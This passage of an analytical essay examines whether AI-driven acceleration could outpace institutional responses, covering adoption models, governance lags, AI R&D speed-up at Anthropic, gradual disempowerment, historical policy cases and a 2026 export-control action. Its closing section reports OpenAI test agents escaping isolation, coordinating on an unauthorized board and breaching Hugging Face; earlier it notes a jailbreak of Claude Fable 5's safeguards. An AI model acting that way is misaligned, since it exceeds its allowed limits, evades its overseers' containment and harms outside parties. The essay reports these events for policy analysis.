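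Gans's argument is strong for a product whose faults appear quickly and whose maker can withdraw it. It is weaker for harms that may need both many users and many years to become visible. Even if everyone adopted the product in its first year, an effect that takes ten years to develop would not appear until much later, and by then the change may be locked in.

In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model in *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), people learn both from expanding a technology and from the passage of time, and some side effects appear only after enough of both. The technology can't shrink once it has expanded, so expanding it slowly keeps open the option of stopping at a smaller scale if bad news arrives. But slower expansion also delays the benefits of a good technology. They add that slower growth gives governments time to write rules and researchers time to find technical remedies. This time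 matters more if, as they suggest, harms become harder to reduce at larger scale.

### The Socio-Institutional Asynchrony Model

Governments could shorten a delay by starting earlier or finishing faster. Kim (2026), in *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI*, compares these options using two S-curves, one for the spread of the technology and one for the share of it that institutions cover. Kim counts the gap as a burden on society wherever the technology curve is higher, and adds it up over time.

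Kim bases the institutional curve on the EU AI Act, assuming that coverage reaches 10 percent when the Act enters into force, 1.67 years after ChatGPT's launch, and 90 percent two years later. Starting a year earlier reduces the total burden by 64.2 percent, while halving the rollout to one year reduces it by 30.3 percent. Kim concludes that governments should start early, with guidelines if necessary, instead of waiting to perfect a law.

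Both figures follow from the formulas, but they depend on an unrealistic technology curve. Kim bases the curve's speed on the computing power used to train AI models, which doubled about every six months, and uses this as a proxy for adoption. The curve puts adoption at 20 percent on the day ChatGPT appeared, 50 percent a year later and 80 percent after two years. Businesses adopted AI far more slowly. Kim describes the assumption as a scenario of maximum pressure.

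The results depend on the assumed adoption curve. If adoption was 10 percent at ChatGPT's launch and takes ten years to reach 90 percent, Kim's formulas give a total burden 86 percent lower than before. An earlier start still cuts the remaining burden by about 80 percent, but halving the rollout time raises it by about 5 percent. The increase occurs because Kim fixes the date of 10 percent coverage. A faster rollout therefore means less coverage before that date, and when adoption is slow, most of the burden falls in that early period.

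Kim also presents a more general finding, that the midpoint of the institutional response is twice as sensitive to the starting date as to the length of the rollout. This follows from defining the midpoint as the starting date plus half the rollout. Starting a year earlier brings the midpoint forward by a year, and shortening the rollout by a year brings it forward by six months. The result would hold for any law phased in this way, whether or not it concerned AI, and it doesn't show which of the two changes a government could make more easily.

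The model also represents coverage as a single number, so it can't distinguish a good rule from a bad one. Kim's method would have counted an AI Act adopted before ChatGPT as an early start, even if it had no rules for general-purpose models. The two-year rollout is also out of date, because the postponed high-risk duties begin at least three years and four months after the Act entered into force. Kim acknowledges that the percentages illustrate tendencies and are not predictions. The case for starting early may still be right, but it needs evidence from actual laws.

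### Measuring the three lags

Better evidence would require the dates when people noticed a change, when officials acted and when help arrived. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) proposes a way to collect these dates for embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that use AI to act in the physical world.

| Lag | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | Firms deploy the machines | Reliable data show where they are and how they change tasks |
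| Institutional | Someone verifies a sign of harm | Government begins a substantive response |
| Distributive | Effects on wages, hours or regional employment become measurable | Support reaches the affected workers or regions |

The effects of automation on work take time to observe. In a warehouse, for example, robots may take over moving goods while people continue to pick and pack them. Everyone keeps the same job title, so employment figures show no change, although workers may have fewer hours or less control over their pace. Robot statistics don't capture these effects either. Factories worldwide had 177 industrial robots per 10,000 employees in 2024, but that figure doesn't show which tasks the robots took over or whether they used general AI models.

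Liu therefore wants large users to report the robots' operating hours, the tasks affected and the hours people still spend on those tasks. Any measure of delay should also record what share of the deployed robots these reports cover, because a government could respond promptly to every robot it knows about while knowing about only a tenth of those in use.

The institutional lag ends when government changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review, starts a funded program or delivers material help. A speech or a preliminary consultation doesn't count. This test is useful, but including formal reviews makes it too easy to pass. An agency that opened a review after a month and then spent seven years on the rule would have an institutional lag of one month, even though its full response took more than seven years.

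The lags can overlap, so adding them up would count some months twice. Liu notes that they don't have to occur in order, since workers may lose income even where officials have good data. There is little direct evidence on general-purpose robots because most are still in research, trials or early commercial use.

The same measures could apply to office work. In 2025, the Stanford payroll study reported a decline in young workers' employment that had begun in late 2022. If AI was the cause, the observational lag was more than two years. But the cause is still in dispute, so by Liu's definition the institutional lag may not have begun. A government could therefore record no institutional lag even though the affected graduates had already been waiting for several years.

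## Whether AI could compress slow harms into a few years

A harm that takes thirty years to become irreversible leaves even a slow legislature time to act. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI will probably speed up technological change so much that institutions lose most of that time. Their argument has three premises:

1. The research effort that AI systems supply grows far faster than human research effort, and it will keep doing so after AI can do nearly all the thinking that research requires.
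2. This effort will produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.
3. People and their institutions will not speed up to the same degree.

Many of the dangers they discuss are sudden, such as new weapons and military coups. For slow-onset harms, the argument also has to assume that technology sets the pace at which the harm unfolds. Otherwise, faster research would not compress the harm, meaning shorten the period over which it builds up.

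### How a century could fit into a decade

Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together, these trends let companies run 25 times as many copies of such a model each year, an increase of 2,400 percent, which is 600 times the growth rate of human research effort.

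That comparison covers only growth rates, not how much research AI does now. If AI did 1 percent as much research as people and that amount kept growing 25-fold a year, after two years AI would do about six times as much as people. But if it can't do some essential part of the work, extra copies may add little. The argument therefore depends on AI reaching parity with human researchers, meaning that AI systems together can do almost all the mental work of research. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this likely within two decades and possible well within one.

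In their cautious scenario for the decade after parity, power shortages prevent larger training runs, and AI research effort grows only fivefold a year. That still comes to a ten-million-fold increase over the decade. (A later passage gives ten billion for a similar case, which doesn't match their table.)

They estimate that a century of progress in a decade would take at least a 600-fold increase in research effort. This figure accounts for diminishing returns, since researchers make the easy discoveries first and people working at the same time duplicate one another's work. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to account for slow experiments and scarce equipment as well.

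Growth economists often represent both kinds of diminishing returns in one formula. Let *A* be the stock of technology and *L* the research effort. New technology then arrives at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *θL*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>φ</sup>,

where *θ* is a constant, *λ* captures duplication and *φ* captures the exhaustion of easy discoveries. A rough calculation with this formula shows how much the requirement depends on duplication.

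1. Dividing both sides by *A*<sup>φ</sup> and adding up over time shows that progress from a given starting point depends only on the total of *L*<sup>λ</sup> over the period.
2. An accelerated decade therefore has to supply the same total as an ordinary century in which *L* grows by 4 percent a year. The value of *φ* makes no difference, because the ordinary century would have run out of easy discoveries too.
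3. If there is no duplication (*λ* = 1), *L* has to grow about 850-fold during the decade.
4. If *λ* = 0.5, so that doubling the number of researchers raises output by only 41 percent, *L* has to grow about 25,000-fold.

Both figures are far below ten million. If AI reached parity and research depended on thinking alone, a century of research progress in a decade would be plausible even under fairly pessimistic assumptions.

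But research also needs experiments. A drug trial has to last long enough for the drug to work or fail, no matter how many AI systems are used in the research. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that they are describing average progress across fields, so fast advances in mathematics and computer science could make up for slower ones in medicine and particle physics. They add that AI could simulate some experiments and design better ones. This is a reasonable defense of their claim about the average, but it is less useful for predicting how soon a particular harm would arrive. A century of progress in mathematics would put few people out of work unless someone turned it into machines or software that employers buy.

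### The compressed twentieth century

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate such a decade by imagining the discoveries of 1925 to 2025 arriving in the ten years after 1925. In their scenario, astronauts walk on the moon in mid-1929, and about 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a different and much riskier decision.

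If everything had sped up equally, including human thought, history would have followed the same course in less time. The danger comes from asymmetric acceleration, in which some processes, such as research, speed up while others, such as elections and court schedules, keep their pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

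Their example of a rigid schedule is the approval of the first COVID-19 vaccine in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration's advisers met almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Since 15 days is only about half of that wait, the delay probably had other causes too.

The effect would be much larger for slower institutions. The EU's AI Act took 40 months to go from proposal to entry into force. If technology advanced ten times as fast, that period would contain about 33 years of change at the present rate. OSHA has taken an average of seven years and nine months to set a workplace standard, which would contain about 77 years of change.

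But the thought experiment doesn't show that society would change this quickly. In it, the Second World War also ends in about seven months, and thirty former colonies write constitutions within a year. Those events depended on armies crossing continents and people negotiating, which new inventions would have sped up only partly. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine that social changes accelerated tenfold too, but whether they would is the question in dispute for slow-onset harms.

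### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI companies are a good place to look for early acceleration because their researchers can use new models first. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and the figure doesn't measure how much sooner the work gets done.

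Anthropic was more cautious about its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible.

METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times that pace.

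The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that other analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to the normal pace would look like acceleration.

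METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, AI has added about 80 percent to the company's earlier pace. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check that attribution, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He may be right, but the redactions leave governments relying on METR's judgment of data that METR itself found hard to interpret.

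Employees' own estimates are far higher. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. In a May 2026 review of an earlier risk report, METR had already criticized the sample size and framing of an Anthropic staff survey. People often misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster.

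The meaning of "productive" also matters. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes an earlier claim of a fourfold gain literally, to mean that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical staff could work four times as fast, in meetings as well as in coding. The post considers this very unlikely. Counting output can also mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain.

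Whether the acceleration continues depends partly on a software feedback loop, in which AI finds ways to improve AI, and the improved AI finds more. The loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles software performance. If the first generation of AI researchers doubles the performance of the next, but that generation improves performance by only half, progress soon levels off. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly 50% chance that the loop would keep accelerating. In some economic models, many years of progress fit into months, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a METR pilot study.

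METR found no major obstacle to further progress at Anthropic in the next twelve months, but it wasn't confident, because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without human help, less than a year away. Yet the public evidence mostly compares one period with another, so it shows that the pace rose but gives little indication of whether it will keep rising. Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the gain came from AI assisting people, and that AI had made few fully autonomous contributions so far.

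The findings support the claim that AI can speed up AI research, at least at one company and on tasks with clear answers. They fall well short of showing a tenfold speed-up across technology as a whole. They also show why officials might notice an acceleration late. Mowshowitz observes that the released models alone could suggest a single jump followed by the old rate of progress, but that the unreleased ones rule this out. Even Anthropic may have been late to recognize how capable its models had become. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

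### When only part of a harm speeds up

A slow-onset harm usually depends on a series of steps, and AI may speed up only some of them. Suppose a harm takes 30 years to go from the first credible sign to lock-in. If a share *f* of that time speeds up tenfold, the harm takes

30 × (1 − *f* + *f*/10) years.

If *f* is 0.5, fifteen of the thirty years stay as they were and the other fifteen shrink to 1.5, for a total of 16.5 years. If *f* is 0.9, three years stay and 27 shrink to 2.7, for a total of 5.7. An institution that needs eight years to respond would have ample time in the first case but too little in the second.

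The table also includes a twofold speed-up and the extreme case in which the accelerated steps take no time. All the inputs are illustrative because nobody has measured *f* for any of the harms discussed here.

| Share that speeds up | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | No time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 22.5 years | 16.5 years | 15 years |
| 80 percent | 18 years | 8.4 years | 6 years |
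| 90 percent | 16.5 years | 5.7 years | 3 years |

With a twofold speed-up, close to METR's central estimate for Anthropic, the harm would still take 15 years to develop even if every step accelerated. With a tenfold speed-up, it would develop faster than an eight-year response only if more than about 81 percent of the process accelerated. As the speed-up grows, the total time soon depends more on the steps that stay slow than on how fast the others become.

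Computer engineers use the same formula, known as Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up. It could also explain how Anthropic's staff might feel 12 times as productive while the company moves only twice as fast. That would happen if about 55 percent of the work sped up twelvefold and the rest, such as waiting for training runs, didn't speed up.

The calculation assumes that the steps come one after another and that the first sign appears at the start. If the slow half of the harm comes first and passes unnoticed, and the sign appears only when the fast half begins, institutions would have 1.5 years to respond instead of 16.5. An early sign therefore helps most when the slow steps come first.

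The share *f* can also change. A company that finds its approval process too slow can drop it, and competition gives it a reason to. This removes a slow step without anyone learning to do it faster.

### Job displacement

AI can shorten several of the steps between the release of a better model and the loss of jobs. It can write much of the software that connects a model to a company's records, and the company can switch to a new model without rebuilding everything.

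Other steps, such as reorganizing a firm, winning customers' trust and changing licensing rules, happen at human pace. These steps have kept diffusion slow so far, and faster research does little to speed them up.

Automating manual jobs also depends on robots. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the dexterity of today's general-purpose robots to that of "an extremely drunk person". Teaching robots to move well is largely a problem of algorithms, so faster AI research could help directly. Robots also have to become cheap, which usually happens as production grows. The price of solar power per watt has fallen more than 200-fold since 1976, but that took about half a century and a 100,000-fold increase in installed capacity. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to spread faster, because AI could design them and direct the workers who build them, but they expect a gradual start, since people would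 have to build the first ones.

This makes a very fast change more plausible in office work than in construction or nursing. But hiring can fall before a firm reorganizes, while retraining can't be sped up in the same way. Someone who retrains as a nurse needs years of study and supervised practice, whether their old occupation shrank over three decades or three years. If many people lost their jobs at once, they would also compete for the same college places and instructors.

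### Concentration of economic power

If AI replaced enough human labor, a larger share of income would go to people who own capital and land. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that capital and land are already distributed much more unequally than income, and that people would find it harder to catch up through work. This concentration can't happen much faster than employers replace workers, so the slow steps in job displacement also delay it.

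A company at the front of AI research could gain power sooner than that. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that when growth keeps accelerating, a small lead gets proportionally larger. Suppose a company's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, and one company starts 10 percent larger than its rival. Its lead grows to 22 percent by the time the rival has doubled in size, and to 83 percent by the time the rival has grown fivefold. If both companies grew exponentially at the same rate, the lead would stay at 10 percent.

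A leader could use such an advantage to file huge numbers of patents, buy land for power plants before others see its value, or influence the rules for its own industry. AI could speed up drafting the patents and searching for sites, but it would do less to speed up building power lines and chip factories or negotiating with the people who live nearby.

Competitors may prevent most of this. Models that anyone can download or rent have stayed within months of the best ones, and research methods spread when employees change jobs. But the same lag matters more as progress speeds up. If the whole industry moved twice as fast, a rival four months behind would be missing as much progress as a rival eight months behind is now.

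The response is slow and depends on people at nearly every stage. The American government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge ruled on remedies almost five years later. AI can help lawyers search documents faster, but witnesses still have to testify and the judge still has to weigh their testimony. A company that has grown powerful in the meantime can also afford a longer defense and more lobbying. Of the harms considered here, this one is perhaps the most likely to become hard to reverse before institutions respond, provided that research keeps accelerating and rivals fail to keep up.

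### Removing people from institutional decisions

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how people might lose control of their institutions without any AI system seizing power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people's participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to serve people who no longer contribute, and those people have less to bargain with. The losses can reinforce one another. For example, firms that profit from automation can use the money to influence the laws on automation.

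The gradual replacement of human decision-makers with AI would be a slow-onset harm, since each step might look like an ordinary improvement. A welfare office might use AI to summarize files, then to recommend decisions, and eventually to make all but the disputed ones. Better models could speed up each of these changes, because an official who rarely finds a mistake has less reason to keep checking. Laws and the public's willingness to let a machine decide still change at a human pace. A law that requires a doctor or a judge to make the decision can delay automation for years.

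But human review can become a formality while the law stays the same. If an official who reviewed 20 cases in an eight-hour day now has to approve 200 AI-prepared cases, the time for each falls from 24 minutes to 2.4. The official still signs every decision, so a survey of the law would show no change. Even institutions with cautious formal policies on AI could in effect remove people from decisions faster this way.

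If an agency replaced its caseworkers with AI and stopped training new ones, reversing the change would be slow. The danger is greater where force is involved. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that even dictators depend on supporters who can refuse orders or change sides. A ruler with a loyal automated army and bureaucracy would have much less to fear from them.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a mechanism but don't offer a measured timetable. The fastest handover of work to AI so far may be at Anthropic, where the share of research that Claude leads rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in six months. But Anthropic's staff are experts in the technology and can check much of the work by running it. A family court can't test a custody decision that way, and a mistake there is much harder to undo.

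Some governments that live on oil revenue need little from taxpayers and give them little say, which fits the argument. Norway is an exception. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and its elected governments have since put much of the money into a public fund. Its experience suggests that people can keep control of a state that no longer depends heavily on their taxes, if strong institutions are in place before the money arrives. If AI compressed this shift into a few years, countries would have less time to build those institutions.

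## Whether faster harm brings a faster response

The compression argument holds only if institutions keep responding at about their current speed. Its critics expect faster harm to bring a faster response. If a region loses its main industry over thirty years, people can mistake the loss for ordinary change. They could hardly miss it if it took three years, and governments can act within days when enough voters are alarmed.

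A faster harm can bring a faster response even if lawmaking doesn't speed up, because people may notice the harm sooner. Take the hypothetical harm that becomes irreversible after thirty years and draws a response that takes fifteen. Suppose it takes ten years for enough people to notice the harm and demand action, and another five to pass and enforce a law. If the harm unfolds three times as fast, it becomes irreversible after ten years, and a response that still took fifteen would come five years too late. But if people also notice the harm three times as soon, they demand action after three years and four months, and the law is passed and enforced after eight years and four months, before the harm becomes irreversible.

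In general, if the harm speeds up by a factor of *k*, the response comes in time when

*P* < (*H* − *N*)/*k*.

*H* is the time to lock-in and *N* is the time until people demand action, both at the original pace. *P* is the time it takes to pass and enforce a law. In the example, institutions could respond in time if the speed-up were less than fourfold. A tenfold speed-up would leave only two years between the first demands and lock-in, so a law that takes five years to pass and enforce would be three years late.

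A fast harm might also get a response that a slow one would never get. A country that loses three million jobs over thirty years loses 100,000 a year, which hardly shows in national statistics, but if it loses them over three years, it loses a million a year.

The critics are relying on two assumptions, that people notice a faster harm sooner and that governments hurry once they do.

### Punctuated equilibrium

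The best-known theory of why governments act quickly at some times and stall at others is punctuated equilibrium, which the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones set out in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They borrowed the term from paleontologists, who used it for species that barely change for long periods and then change quickly. They argued that policy follows a similar pattern because politicians can attend to only a few problems at once.

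Legislatures leave most subjects to small groups of committee members, officials and lobbyists. These specialists share an understanding of the subject and usually deal with outside complaints by making minor adjustments. Opponents can break their control by changing how the public sees the subject, or by taking it to a different committee, court or level of government. News coverage then draws in politicians, whose hearings and speeches produce more coverage. Policy may change more in one year than in the previous twenty, after which another group of specialists takes over.

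Civilian nuclear power was one of their main examples. In the 1950s, Americans mostly heard about it as a source of cheap energy, and its supporters in Congress and the Atomic Energy Commission controlled policy. When critics drew attention to its dangers, they found allies in other committees, the courts and state governments, and the industry lost its protected position.

In 1998, Jones, Baumgartner and James True tested the theory on inflation-adjusted changes in dozens of American federal budget categories from 1947 to 1995. If budget makers weighed many independent signals each year and adjusted spending in proportion, the changes should roughly follow a bell curve. Compared with a bell curve, the actual changes included more tiny ones, fewer moderate ones and far more huge ones. To illustrate how much this matters, the table compares a bell curve with a Laplace curve of the same standard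 deviation. The Laplace curve is a simple curve with the same general shape as the budget data.

| Size of the yearly change | Bell curve | Laplace curve |
|---|---|---|
| Less than half a standard deviation | 38 percent | 51 percent |
| Between one and two | 27 percent | 18 percent |
| More than four | 1 in 15,800 | 1 in 290 |

In 2003, Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen tested whether budgets jump simply because wars and recessions arrive suddenly. They compared several stages of American politics and found that laws and budgets changed more abruptly than election results and news coverage. The harder it is for an institution to reach a decision, the more its decisions come in bursts. In 2009, a larger team, again including Jones and Baumgartner, found the same general pattern in the budgets of several other Western democracies.

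This evidence supports about half of the critics' case, because governments do sometimes move much faster than their average. But the obstacles that produce these bursts also make governments neglect a growing problem beforehand, and the budget figures don't show that the bursts came when the need was greatest. The theory also doesn't predict how much damage it takes to start a burst.

### Three earlier cases

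Three harms that developed at very different speeds give some idea of how closely the response follows the harm.

| Harm | First credible warning | First national law | Effective remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline (petrol) in the United States | 1924–25 | 1970 | 1986 |
| Import competition from China | 2001–03 | 2002 | None that restored the affected areas |
| Layoffs in the COVID-19 pandemic | January to March 2020 | March 2020 | April 2020, for most households |

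American companies began selling leaded gasoline in 1923. In October 1924, five workers who made the lead additive at a New Jersey refinery died, some after violent hallucinations. Several cities and states, including New York City, banned the fuel within weeks, and the manufacturer suspended sales in May 1925. But a government committee that examined drivers and garage workers for several months found no good grounds for banning leaded gasoline, and sales resumed in 1926.

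The fast response dealt with the sudden poisoning of workers but not the slow exposure of everyone else. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, predicted in 1925 that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public and the government recognized the danger. He was right. Congress gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) power over fuel additives 45 years later, in the Clean Air Act of 1970. Carmakers then needed unleaded fuel for another reason, because lead ruins the catalytic converters that clean exhaust. In 1986, the EPA cut the limit on lead per gallon by about 90 percent from the previous year. Average blood lead levels fell by 78 percent between the late 1970s and about 1990, but the decline came too late for the children who had already grown up breathing lead.

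Import competition from China was much faster. China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, after Congress had voted to make low tariffs on Chinese goods permanent. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated in 2016 that Chinese competition eliminated between 2 million and 2.4 million US jobs from 1999 to 2011. Towns with furniture, clothing or toy factories could lose their main employer in a year or two.

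Washington paid little attention to the jobs lost to Chinese imports. The loss of two million jobs over twelve years averaged about 14,000 a month, while American employers as a whole laid off close to two million people a month. Shoppers everywhere gained from cheaper goods. Factories were also cutting jobs because of automation and the 2001 recession, so the cause was hard to establish. *The China Syndrome*, the study by Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson that persuaded many economists, did not appear in a journal until 2013.

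James Feigenbaum and Andrew Hall found in 2015 that members of Congress from districts hit harder by Chinese imports cast more protectionist votes on trade bills, but there were too few of them to change national policy. A law from 2000 already allowed the president to impose temporary tariffs when a surge of Chinese imports hurt an American industry. The U.S. International Trade Commission found such damage four times under George W. Bush, and he refused relief each time. No president used the power until 2009, when Barack Obama imposed tariffs on Chinese tires.

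Congress expanded a retraining program for workers displaced by imports in August 2002, but the program stayed tiny. According to *The China Syndrome*, each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker raised total government payments by about $58 per resident, and only 23 cents of that came from the program. Donald Trump imposed broad tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, but Autor and colleagues later found that the tariffs had no sizable effect on employment in the industries they protected.

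Speed alone evidently doesn't draw political attention, at least when the losses are local and the country seems to be doing well. An even faster shock might have drawn it. If the same losses had come in a tenth of the time, employers would have cut 140,000 to 170,000 jobs a month for over a year, not far below the monthly losses in the 2001 recession. Congress would surely have noticed, though it might not have acted quickly. It didn't extend unemployment benefits in response to the 2001 recession until March 2002, more than three months after the recession ended.

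The pandemic shows how quickly a government can act when nobody disputes the harm or its cause. Nearly 3.3 million Americans filed new unemployment claims in the week ending March 21, 2020, more than four times the previous record. Senate leaders had introduced the CARES Act on March 19. The Senate passed it 96 to 0, and Trump signed it on March 27. It provided about $2.2 trillion, including $1,200 for most adults and an extra $600 a week for the unemployed. By mid-April, the money was reaching tens of millions of bank accounts. The government could send it quickly because the tax authority already had people's account details from earlier refunds and every state already had an unemployment office.

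The CARES Act probably kept millions of people out of poverty, but the rush to deliver aid led to waste. The government sent about $1.4 billion to dead people, and auditors later estimated that fraud in pandemic unemployment programs had cost at least $100 billion. Congress let the extra $600 in weekly unemployment benefits expire at the end of July 2020, when unemployment was still above 10 percent, and did not pass another large relief package until late December.

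### The June 2026 export-control action

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of its most capable model with added safeguards against hacking. It gave a small number of trusted organizations Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on June 11. The next day, the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models.

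Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. It required a license before any foreign national, including those in the United States or employed by Anthropic, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it took both models offline for everyone by 10 p.m. No American government was known to have used export controls against a particular frontier model before, according to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

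On June 26, the government let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring general access to Fable the next day.

The government could act this quickly because it used a power it already had. The Commerce Department can send a company a private letter saying that a particular export needs a license, and has done so fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. The department didn't have to publish a proposal or take comments. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that such letters don't need the approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments either, according to S&P Global (2026). He also denied that the decision rested on a phone call, and said the government had assessed the risk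 itself.

It is less clear whether the power covers AI models. One of the two provisions Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, yet his order covered all foreign nationals. The order also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although users never receive the model itself. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software was not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department this authority, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked it.

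Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal basis for the controls novel and uncertain, while Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers it plausible. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23. The department lifted the controls a week later, which left a court little time to rule on the question.

It is also hard to tell how much danger the order averted. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same software flaws as Fable. It also reports that every model tested could reproduce a demonstration of how to exploit one of those flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government has not published an assessment to compare it with. If Anthropic is right, the order removed two models from the market and left the same capability available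 elsewhere.

In response to the order, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also agreed to give officials earlier access to future models and to report serious jailbreaks quickly. The whole response took 20 days from Jassy's call. Few responses to a technological risk have been as fast, but the government was acting on a potential harm, which could have been small.

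### Presidential regulation

Ramzanali and Lenhart describe the June action as presidential regulation. The term comes from *Presidential Regulation* (Meyer and Sitaraman, 2025), where it means presidents regulating the economy with their own constitutional or statutory powers, in ways Congress did not explicitly contemplate. The June order fits imperfectly, since a cabinet secretary issued it under a law on exports, but it had the features that make presidential regulation fast. The president doesn't have to follow the notice-and-comment procedure that slows agencies, and judges tend to defer to him on foreign affairs and national security.

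Meyer and Sitaraman expect presidents to regulate this way more often because polarization has nearly stalled Congress and the Supreme Court has made ambitious agency rules harder to defend. In a review for Jotwell, a site where law professors recommend new scholarship, Richard Murphy suspects that the main cause is Congress's loss of interest and capacity. Punctuated equilibrium would predict this shift, because people who can't get a decision from one institution look for another with fewer obstacles.

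The same lack of procedure makes the results easy to undo. President Biden's 2023 order on reporting the largest AI models relied on an emergency-production law and lasted less than fifteen months before Trump revoked it. Meyer and Sitaraman also argue that presidential regulation is less transparent and less accountable, since presidents choose which experts and companies to consult. In June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to customers the government had approved, and OpenAI complied without an order. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, objected to "the government picking the customers", according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*.

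A president's ability to act quickly can still be useful. If Fable's jailbreak had let criminals attack banks, few people would have wanted Commerce to spend four years on a rule. After the emergency, though, developers still need to know when they might need a license, and Mayer Brown notes that the department could tell them by publishing technical criteria for the models that concern it. When House committee members asked about broader rules, Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", although he expected further rules on model releases.

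### From the Hugging Face breach to the accord

The next event did more visible damage. Between July 11 and 13, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. In an August investigation, METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part, after exchanging messages on an unauthorized board.

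OpenAI acted before the government did. It moved to contain the agents in July and announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in early September. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating AI companies, but Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role, so it was not a response to the breach.

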